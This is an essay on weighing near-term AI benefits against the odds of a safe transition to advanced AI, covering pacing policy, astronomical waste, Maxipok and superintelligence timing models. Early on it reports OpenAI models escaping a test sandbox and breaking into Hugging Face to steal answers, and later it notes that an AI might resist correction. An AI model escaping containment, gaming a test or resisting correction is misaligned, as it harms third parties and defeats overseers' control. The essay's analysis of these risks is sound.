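# Near-term benefits from AI and the odds of a good transition: how each goal affects alignment research

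## The two goals and how they reach alignment research

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to do good can pursue two goals. The near-term goal is to maximize the benefits from AI over the coming years, such as income, cures and services. The transition goal is to maximize the probability that the transition to advanced AI goes well. This transition is the period in which AI passes human ability at nearly all intellectual work and changes society as a result.

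The worst outcome of a transition is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would count, even if everybody survived it, but a deep recession would not, because countries recover from recessions.

Most people want both near-term benefits from AI and a good transition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He also argues in the essay for slowing AI down. The two goals conflict only when a choice gives more of one and less of the other, and alignment research involves many such choices.

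Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is hard because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so what it ends up pursuing can differ from what they had in mind. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of hacking skill, two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment and reached the open internet. To get a high score without solving the problems as OpenAI intended, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers.

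Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. The OpenAI models needed capability to find a security hole that nobody had known about, but using it against another company was a failure of alignment. Some projects improve both capability and alignment, so the two kinds of research can't always be clearly separated.

### An 80% chance now or an 85% chance later

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies. Under policy A, companies release their best systems and the benefits start now. The transition has an 80% chance of going well. Under policy B, companies hold those systems back for two years, alignment researchers use the time, and the chance rises to 85%.

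Someone who holds only the near-term goal picks A, because it brings two more years of cures and income. B is the choice for someone who holds only the transition goal, even if the delay were twenty years or the gain a tenth of a point. Neither seems very plausible as a complete view. Most people would give up some near-term benefits for those five points, but not all of them, and they need an exchange rate between the two goals to say how much.

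The arithmetic is short. Let *b* be the value of one year of near-term benefits, and let *V* be how much better a good transition is than a bad one. Leaving out whatever the two policies have in common:

- Policy A is worth 0.80*V* + 2*b*.
- Policy B is worth 0.85*V*.

B is better when 0.05*V* is more than 2*b*, that is, when a good transition is worth more than forty years of near-term benefits (*V* > 40*b*). The threshold in years is the length of the delay divided by the gain in probability. If two years of extra alignment research raised the odds by one percentage point instead of five, the threshold would be two hundred years. If they didn't raise the odds at all, B would only delay the near-term benefits.

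The size of *V* depends a lot on who counts. It stays on the scale of remaining lifetimes if only people now alive count, but becomes enormous if everyone who might ever live does. The astronomical waste argument starts from that enormous value.

The example is simpler than any real decision, mainly because nobody has measured the real probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and a chance of 90% or more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A 20% chance of failure is at the top of the lower range, and people who disagree that widely about the starting odds will probably also disagree about how two years would change them.

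It is also uncertain how much benefit would be lost to a delay. Holding back new systems for two years would delay the benefits by less than two years if something else is already holding them up. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a new drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through regulators in the United States and Europe, and he expects AI to overload that system unless governments reform it. If drug candidates are already waiting for approval, a better model would lengthen the queue before it led to more cures. He therefore recommends binding safety tests for the most capable models and quicker approval for the medicines that AI helps to find. Quicker approval would serve the near-term goal without lowering the odds of a good transition.

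### Two other disputes

Whether to speed AI up or pause it is a question about means, separate from the choice between the goals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants development to go more slowly. Soares wants society to have the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. They disagree about policy, but both are trying to improve the odds of a good transition.

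Someone with the transition goal can even favour speed, if a less careful country would probably get there first otherwise. Amodei gives this as one of the reasons against a pause. Someone who cared only about the next ten years of benefits would also have a reason to want some caution now, because it could help avoid a political backlash. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist and Khan worry that if AI starts to cause serious harm, public pressure could push politicians into draconian measures, and they point to a proposed ban on AI data centres.

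The other dispute is about present and future harms. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected that the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The legal scholar Ryan Calo named privacy, bias and environmental damage, and the linguist Emily Bender called the talk of extinction a distraction tactic.

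Whether the two causes compete for resources is partly a factual question. Krakovna (2018) reviewed the resources in question in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* and found real competition only over media attention. Krakovna thought the two pools of funding were both growing and overlapped little, since the donors who funded work on advanced AI would mostly not have funded anything else. This was one researcher's impression, given without figures, of a field that was very small then and is much larger now.

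A researcher who studies biased hiring software and one who studies extinction are both trying to prevent harm. Their dispute is about which risks to address first. It leaves out AI's benefits, so neither has to say how many cures they would give up for a safer transition.

### Money, computing power and time

Alignment research needs money, computing power and time, and either goal can supply them or take them away.

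Money comes largely from selling AI. Pursuing the near-term goal brings in customers whose payments can cover alignment researchers' salaries, but it also gives a company reasons to spend that money on its next product. Slowing down to improve the odds of a good transition can reduce that income. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, argued in June that companies earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. His argument concerns a company's overall finances and doesn't establish whether alignment teams would lose money before or after other teams.

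The two goals compete more directly for computing power. The same processors can answer customers' requests, train a stronger model or run alignment experiments, and time spent on one job is lost to the others. Serving more customers now can pay for more processors later, while people with the transition goal have proposed reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety.

The most obvious benefit of a delay is time. In the September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment. But he adds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

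If that is right, a year of alignment research is worth more when researchers have stronger models to study, and capability research has to build those models first. Stronger models also help do the research. One commenter whom thezvi quotes stopped thinking that slowing down was pointless after seeing how much AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) sped up the best alignment researchers. So the value of a year's delay depends on when it happens, and the five points in the invented example could be too high for 2023 and too low for 2026. Amodei has a commercial stake in having built the models that make the time useful, but that doesn't affect whether the point about bacteria is right.

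### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing or scheduling the development of the most capable AI systems. The signers write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They make one request, which is for the US government to back work with other countries on the technical methods and rules that pacing automated AI development would require.

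They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage missed this, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The confusion is understandable, because Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in an interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison later reported 1,324. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A breakdown from the first evening, which thezvi reprints, listed 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Together they made up about 4% of the three workforces, as estimated from LinkedIn,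 but included a large share of the senior scientists. Some signers were clearly thinking about both goals. One at OpenAI, who goes by viemccoy, told readers who favour acceleration that they were all on the side of ending death and disease, and promised to fight against a permanent pause.

Critics replied within days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the main complaints:

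- The companies wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to keep competitors out.
- The signers were showing off their virtue.
- They were naive about China.
- They were asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

O'Callahan (2026), one of the signers, responded to the charge of bad motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* by saying that every signer O'Callahan knew was sincere. That may well be true, but sincere people can also end up with rules that suit their employers. The statement itself contains a better answer to the complaint that companies could simply stop. A company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and the transition may be no safer for it. The companies still have some responsibility, though. John Schulman, one of the most prominent signers, wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before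 the government got involved.

The remaining objections bear on the two goals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, which makes a slowdown expensive in the near term, although share prices are a poor measure of benefits such as cures and services. The worry about China can belong to either goal. If a Chinese lead would make catastrophe more likely, a unilateral slowdown could fail even the transition goal. Soares complained from the other side that the statement was too soft, and objected to its opening phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that the potential is good.

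The argument intensified in September, after Amodei's essay called for a real slowdown. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump refused, saying China would catch up, and the Chinese government dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but did not want the industry to set its own pace, and noted that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of the month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

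Pacing might set back the near-term goal less than the word suggests. Fist and Khan propose that if the government needs to restrain automated AI research, it should encourage companies to move researchers and computing power into spreading existing AI through the economy and into research that makes further automation safer. Customers would then get more from AI during the slowdown, and alignment research would get more people and processors. Fist and Khan do not estimate how much would move, and a company that expects to win by automating its research first has a reason to resist. They also want the United States to extend its lead in AI so that it has more time to manage the risks. A reader objected in a comment on the article that extending the lead would presumably mean more of the capability work that pacing is meant to hold back.

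## Why the odds can outweigh years of benefits

In the example of the two policies, the choice depended on how many years of near-term benefits a good transition is worth. The best-known argument for a very large number of years comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper concerns advanced technology in general, hardly mentions AI, and at first seems to argue for hurrying.

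### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He supposes that a very advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could be alive at once. If each life lasted a century, or about three billion seconds, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> per second. Bostrom assumes that most of these lives would be worth living.

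Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date when humanity settles the stars by years or decades at most. A delay of that length would lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe could prevent settlement entirely and lose nearly all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

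Bostrom gives only the result, but the sum is easy to reconstruct. Let *T* be the number of years that the settled future could last, *v* the value of each year, and *p* the probability of getting there. The expected value, meaning the value multiplied by its probability, is *pvT*. A delay of *d* years that raises the probability by Δ changes this to (*p* + Δ)*v*(*T* − *d*). The delay is worth it when

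*d* < *T*Δ / (*p* + Δ).

If the future lasts one billion years, raising the odds of a good transition from 99% to 100% would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Raising them from 50% to 51% would justify nearly 20 million. Policy B, which raised the odds from 80% to 85% with a two-year delay, would still be the right choice if the delay were 58 million years.

The value of each year, *v*, cancels out because delay and catastrophe both take away a share of the same future. How much delay a percentage point is worth therefore depends on how long that future lasts, not on the trillions of lives per second. The number of lives matters only when someone compares the future with something outside it, such as the people whom a new drug would save this year.

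Besides a long future, the argument assumes aggregation, meaning that a person's welfare doesn't count for less just because many other people are also well off. It also assumes that welfare doesn't count for less because it comes later, and it relies on the impersonal view, on which the welfare of all possible future people counts, including people who may never exist. Bostrom doesn't think it requires utilitarianism, since someone who also values friendship, character or beauty can add those up across the same enormous future.

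Bostrom argues that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting impartially for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Following Maxipok is close to pursuing the transition goal alone.

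### If only existing people count

Bostrom makes an exception for people with a person-affecting view, who think an outcome matters through its effect on existing people. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills people and ruins their plans, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. The view also leaves out most future people, because almost any big policy changes who has children and when. Different people are born as a result, and the policy can't have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

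Suppose first that nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it very important but not the only thing that matters. One percentage point of extinction risk comes to 0.4 years of life per person, or about five months, instead of 10 million years.

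Policy B's five points would be worth two years of life to the average person, but the near-term benefits would arrive two years late. Policy B is better unless a year of those benefits is worth as much to the average person as an extra year of life. AI that cured most major diseases might come close to that, but better software and somewhat higher incomes probably wouldn't.

Some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit if medicine became able to reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts. Those people might gain billions of years of experience with greatly expanded minds, so even a 1% chance could dominate the calculation. A catastrophe would destroy that chance for everyone, but a delay would also destroy it for anyone who died of old age in the meantime. Someone with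 a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh deaths from catastrophe against deaths from delay, and speed regains much of its importance. Bostrom returned to this balance in 2026 with a model of when to launch superintelligence.

A person can care a great deal about extinction without accepting that improving the odds always comes first. Bostrom's stronger conclusion requires counting people who may never exist, which is intuitive to many people but not to many others.

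### How long is the future?

Even if we accept the impersonal view, the future might be much smaller than Bostrom supposes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that total welfare is what matters, but disputes the numbers.

Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come, so cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. But that cut has to apply to the risk over the whole billion years. Surviving one catastrophe this century leaves ten million more centuries in which another could happen. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry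 most about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%.

If each century carries the same risk *r*, humanity can expect to survive about (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. That is four centuries at 20% and 99 at 1%. Thorstad's recalculation shows how much this shrinks the expected number of future lives:

| Scenario | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 0.1% risk per century |
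|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 billion people | 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Earth, 10 billion people | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

The same correction changes how much delay a one-point improvement in the odds justifies. At 20% risk per century, the expected future is 400 years, and one percentage point justifies a delay of roughly four years instead of 10 million. At 1% risk per century it justifies about a hundred years, and at 0.1% about a thousand. Policy B would be worthwhile in all three cases, since it gains five points for a two-year delay. But someone who expects 20% risk in every century can't treat the odds as the only thing that matters.

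In another paper, described in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad argues at length that more danger makes it less valuable to prevent a catastrophe. If the risk stays high, whoever survives this century will probably not last much longer anyway. His conclusion may seem odd because people usually stress how high the risk is to show that it deserves attention.

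The risks that a programme leaves untouched matter for the same reason. Alignment research doesn't stop pandemics, for example. Thorstad gives the example of a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would lower biological risk by 1%. On the most favourable published model, it would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme's effect lasts only for this century, Thorstad puts the cost at $250–1,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health. The correction is smaller for a programme aimed at the largest single risk, as many alignment researchers believe theirs is.

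The number of future people also depends on how many children people want. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and a population shrinks once the rate stays below about two. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20–30 billion more people, roughly three times the number alive now, will be born if the rate settles at 1.66. The projection leaves out digital minds and assumes that present habits last for centuries, which is doubtful if AI changes society as much as expected.

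Even if humanity settles space, the large estimates of the value of survival still depend on a low risk of extinction. Thorstad reworks a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending on survival beats spending on global health only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If each new colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

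The main reply to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Risk might fall because people spread to many star systems, so that no single disaster could reach everyone, or because advanced AI guards against later dangers. Even a 1% chance of a safe, billion-year future adds 10 million expected years, which makes reducing risk by one percentage point worth a delay of about 100,000 years.

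Thorstad objects to this move in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on the blog Reflective Altruism, arguing that the time of perils hypothesis is not very plausible to begin with. Its defenders haven't given enough evidence to change that, Thorstad says, so it deserves a low probability. But the probability would have to fall below about one in 2.5 million before a billion-year future added less to the total than the 400 years that Thorstad's 20% risk allows. A probability that low seems hard to justify, even though the evidence may be too weak to support 1%.

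A separate problem is that the loss from delay depends on what ends humanity's future. Bostrom treats the end as fixed, because stars burn out whatever people do. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that humanity might instead end through its own inventions. In that case, advancing all progress by a year also makes the end come a year earlier. People reach the better years sooner but lose one year at today's quality of life, and the rest of the future is unchanged. Delaying all progress would then not reduce the value of the long-term future.

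Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and his argument covers progress as a whole rather than AI alone. But it means that the benefits of past progress can't show whether faster progress is good from now on.

### Discounting and tiny probabilities

Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Bostrom says that some discounting would leave the conclusion intact. This is right about the size of the loss, because 10<sup>23</sup> people is still an enormous number after a large discount, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the trade-off between delay and risk, where the size of the future cancels out.

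At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 1%, as does an extra percentage point of existential risk. Policy B is still better at that rate, but it becomes worse once the rate exceeds about 3%. Because the result depends almost entirely on the discount rate, the choice of rate needs a good defence.

Some reasons for discounting are uncontroversial. People who expect to be richer later will get less out of an extra dollar then, and a future benefit may never arrive. But reducing 10 million years to one requires discounting welfare itself merely because it comes later. Ord calls a case for speed that depends on this "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Most utilitarians agree, since the same pain is as bad in 2300 as it is today.

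Others object to fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting a tiny probability of an enormous benefit decide what to do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives the example of choosing whether to spend $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or on helping many people now with near-certainty.

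If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the alignment money saves 80,000 lives in expectation. The same money spent on bed nets against malaria would save 200,000, at the $5,000 per life that Thorstad quotes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Bed nets therefore save more lives if only living people count. If possible future people count too, the alignment money saves many times more in expectation, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

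Greaves and MacAskill consider the charge of fanaticism one of the most pressing objections, but reply that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own. Someone who rejects it must hold that, at some point, no increase in a benefit can make up for a very slight fall in its probability. That is hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than giving up 200,000 lives for a tiny chance of a much larger benefit.

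For society as a whole, the objection has less force against alignment research. Even the lowest expert estimate Soares described was 2%, and people don't ignore a 2% chance of dying. The tiny probability in the example is the chance that one donor's money makes a difference. A decision by governments or by all the leading companies together could plausibly change the odds by whole percentage points, in which case it isn't a long shot.

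### What counts as going well

This section has so far treated a transition as either going well or ending in catastrophe, but the line between the two isn't obvious. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) rejects defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humans might evolve into another species, or give way to AI systems with lives as good as ours, and neither need be a disaster from an impartial standpoint. That definition would also leave out permanent dictatorships. Greaves considers instead defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. One drawback is that people living under a new dictatorship couldn't be sure it counted, since it might turn out to be temporary.

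That definition still leaves out every loss that isn't large. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that this makes Maxipok a bad guide. In their main example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk but also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable from then on.

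Let the future be worth *V* if humanity survives without the government. The expected value is then 0.99*V* without it and 0.95*V* with it. MacAskill and Assadi split the difference into two parts:

- Existential impact, from the change in the probability of survival: (1.00 − 0.99) × *V* = +0.01*V*.
- Trajectory impact, from the change in how good survival is: 1.00 × (0.95*V* − *V*) = −0.05*V*.

The government makes things worse by 0.04*V*, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing it. The government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

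The same can happen with AI. Suppose policy B worked by giving one government control over all advanced AI, and this made every good future 6% less valuable. Its expected value would be 0.85 × 0.94*V*, or slightly under 0.80*V*. Policy B would then be worse than policy A even without counting any cures.

Maxipok would be safe from MacAskill and Assadi's objection if possible futures fell into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, and nothing people did could put the future anywhere else. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it. Bostrom has defended something like it by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out.

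Another defence is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. A happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people might already be close to that limit, so survival would be most of what mattered. MacAskill and Assadi think there is no similar limit to how bad a future can be, because more suffering always makes things worse. Futures could therefore still differ enormously in how bad they were.

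Or perhaps the best uses of matter and energy are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but don't think Dichotomy would follow even if it were true. Different groups might divide up space, and only some of them might put their share to its best use. The future could then have any value between the extremes, and a small change in the groups' shares would matter. This seems to be their most convincing argument. But if there were very many groups, the average value of what they did with their shares might be hard for anyone to change, and survival would again be the main question.

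Defenders of Maxipok can reply more simply that bad lock-in already counts as an existential catastrophe. A world government that fixed authoritarian rule in place forever might well destroy far more than 5% of the future's value, so Maxipok would oppose it. This is a fair point about real dictatorships, but it doesn't answer the example as stated, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count. Stretching the definition to cover every permanent loss would turn Maxipok into advice to do whatever is best, which is true but unhelpful.

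A rule of thumb can also be useful despite some counterexamples. Rival governments might agree not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should shape it. Avoiding catastrophe may therefore be the more useful goal for them, even if it is not quite the correct one.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses rough numbers to show what Maxipok leaves out. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

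The 10% figure is mostly a philosophical judgement, and anyone who thinks a happy and peaceful society would be nearly as good as possible will reject it. Even if the figure is right, a larger problem isn't necessarily a better one to work on, because it may be harder to make progress on. Researchers at least know what it would mean for an AI system not to kill everyone. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to this view and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in priority.

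MacAskill's own proposal for a good transition is "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many options would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. This is a vaguer target than an OK outcome, but it rules out the world government in the example, which is the right choice under Maxipok.

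### Alignment research and its competitors

If Bostrom is right, alignment research matters almost entirely because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. A project that makes chatbots more helpful without lowering that risk would deserve almost no resources. Alignment research would compete for resources with other ways of lowering existential risk, such as preventing engineered pandemics or pacing AI. On a person-affecting view, or with Thorstad's more pessimistic numbers, it would also compete with medicine and malaria nets. It may still be the better use of resources, but showing that requires a comparison.

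The case for alignment also depends on which events have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reject the view that only the end of civilisation does, and that even the effects of a dictatorship eventually fade. They think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, because AI systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups and enforce a constitution indefinitely. If the view they reject were right, they point out, the rule would be to maximize the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. This rule would not support alignment research, because AI systems that replaced humanity would themselves be such a civilisation.

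If they are right, the content of alignment research matters as well as the amount. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and also to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility alone would help prevent an AI takeover, but a perfectly corrigible system would also serve a dictator. The two aims can conflict, since an AI with firm values might resist correction if those values turned out to be wrong.

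Alignment would also compete with more causes. MacAskill and Assadi suggest work on keeping any one country or company from dominating advanced AI, on the legal rights of digital beings, and on who gets to settle space. They also suggest adding clauses to major treaties that would force later governments to renew them. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) discusses a wider set of candidates, including better institutions, saving money for later philanthropists, and faster economic growth. Since faster growth is one of the candidates, caring about the far future doesn't by itself settle how fast to develop AI.

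These aims do overlap. One participant in an online debate, *Discussion Thread*, thought that a lot of work on AI risk would both help humanity survive and improve the future that followed. Pacing AI development may do both. MacAskill and Assadi list changing the timing of advanced AI among the ways to give humanity longer to deliberate. A slower transition could give alignment researchers time to make AI safe and everyone else time to decide what to do with it, as long as the body setting the pace doesn't gain permanent control.

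## How long to wait before launching superintelligence

Policy B held AI systems back for exactly two years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a series of models to examine how long a government should wait if it could choose the length of the delay. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The models treat its launch as a single event, although the real process might be more gradual.

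The paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as a shock to those who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have dangerous surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill the patient later. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting isn't safe either.

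### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

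The cost is the launch risk, which is the probability that deploying superintelligent AI at a given date causes an existential catastrophe. In these models the catastrophe kills everyone. If the launch risk is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be how good a year of life is before and after. Someone can expect *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − *x*)*q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> with one. Launching is therefore better when

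*x* < 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The model assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. More importantly, the model compares launching with never launching, so a gamble that passes this test can still be much worse than waiting ten years.

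### Waiting for a safer launch

Now suppose that the launch risk falls as alignment research and other safety work advance. If it starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a steady rate *k*, then after *t* years it is *P* = *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>. Someone alive today can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

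more years. The first term is the life they get before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting slightly longer changes this total in several ways. Per year of waiting, the safer launch adds *kP* × 1,400 years, and the person also gets one more year of ordinary life. Against that, they might die before the launch, which costs *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*) × 1,400 years. The gains and the loss are equal when

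*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*k* + *m*<sub>0</sub>),

and that is the launch risk at which to stop waiting. Bostrom gets the same result by setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero.

The following example is the author's arithmetic, not Bostrom's. Let the launch risk start at 50%, with *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400.

- If *k* = 0.1, so that the risk falls by about a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.5 years, when the risk is 19%.
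- If *k* = 1, the best wait is about 3 years, and the risk at launch is 2.4%.
- If *k* = 0.01, the threshold is 69%. The risk is already below that, so the best choice is to launch immediately at 50%.

In the first case, a year of waiting at the start adds about 71 years of expected life and takes away 17.5. After 9.5 years, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years. By then about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died, but life expectancy is 899 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

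The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58.1 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
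| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the waits are short, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and hardly worthwhile when it is very slow. Waits of a decade or more appear only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

The 1,400-year figure matters less here than it did for the 97%. If people lived for a million years after the launch, the best wait in the example with *k* = 0.1 would be 9.2 years instead of 9.5. The best wait changes much more if the gain is small, rising to about 20 years if people would gain only 20 extra years of life.

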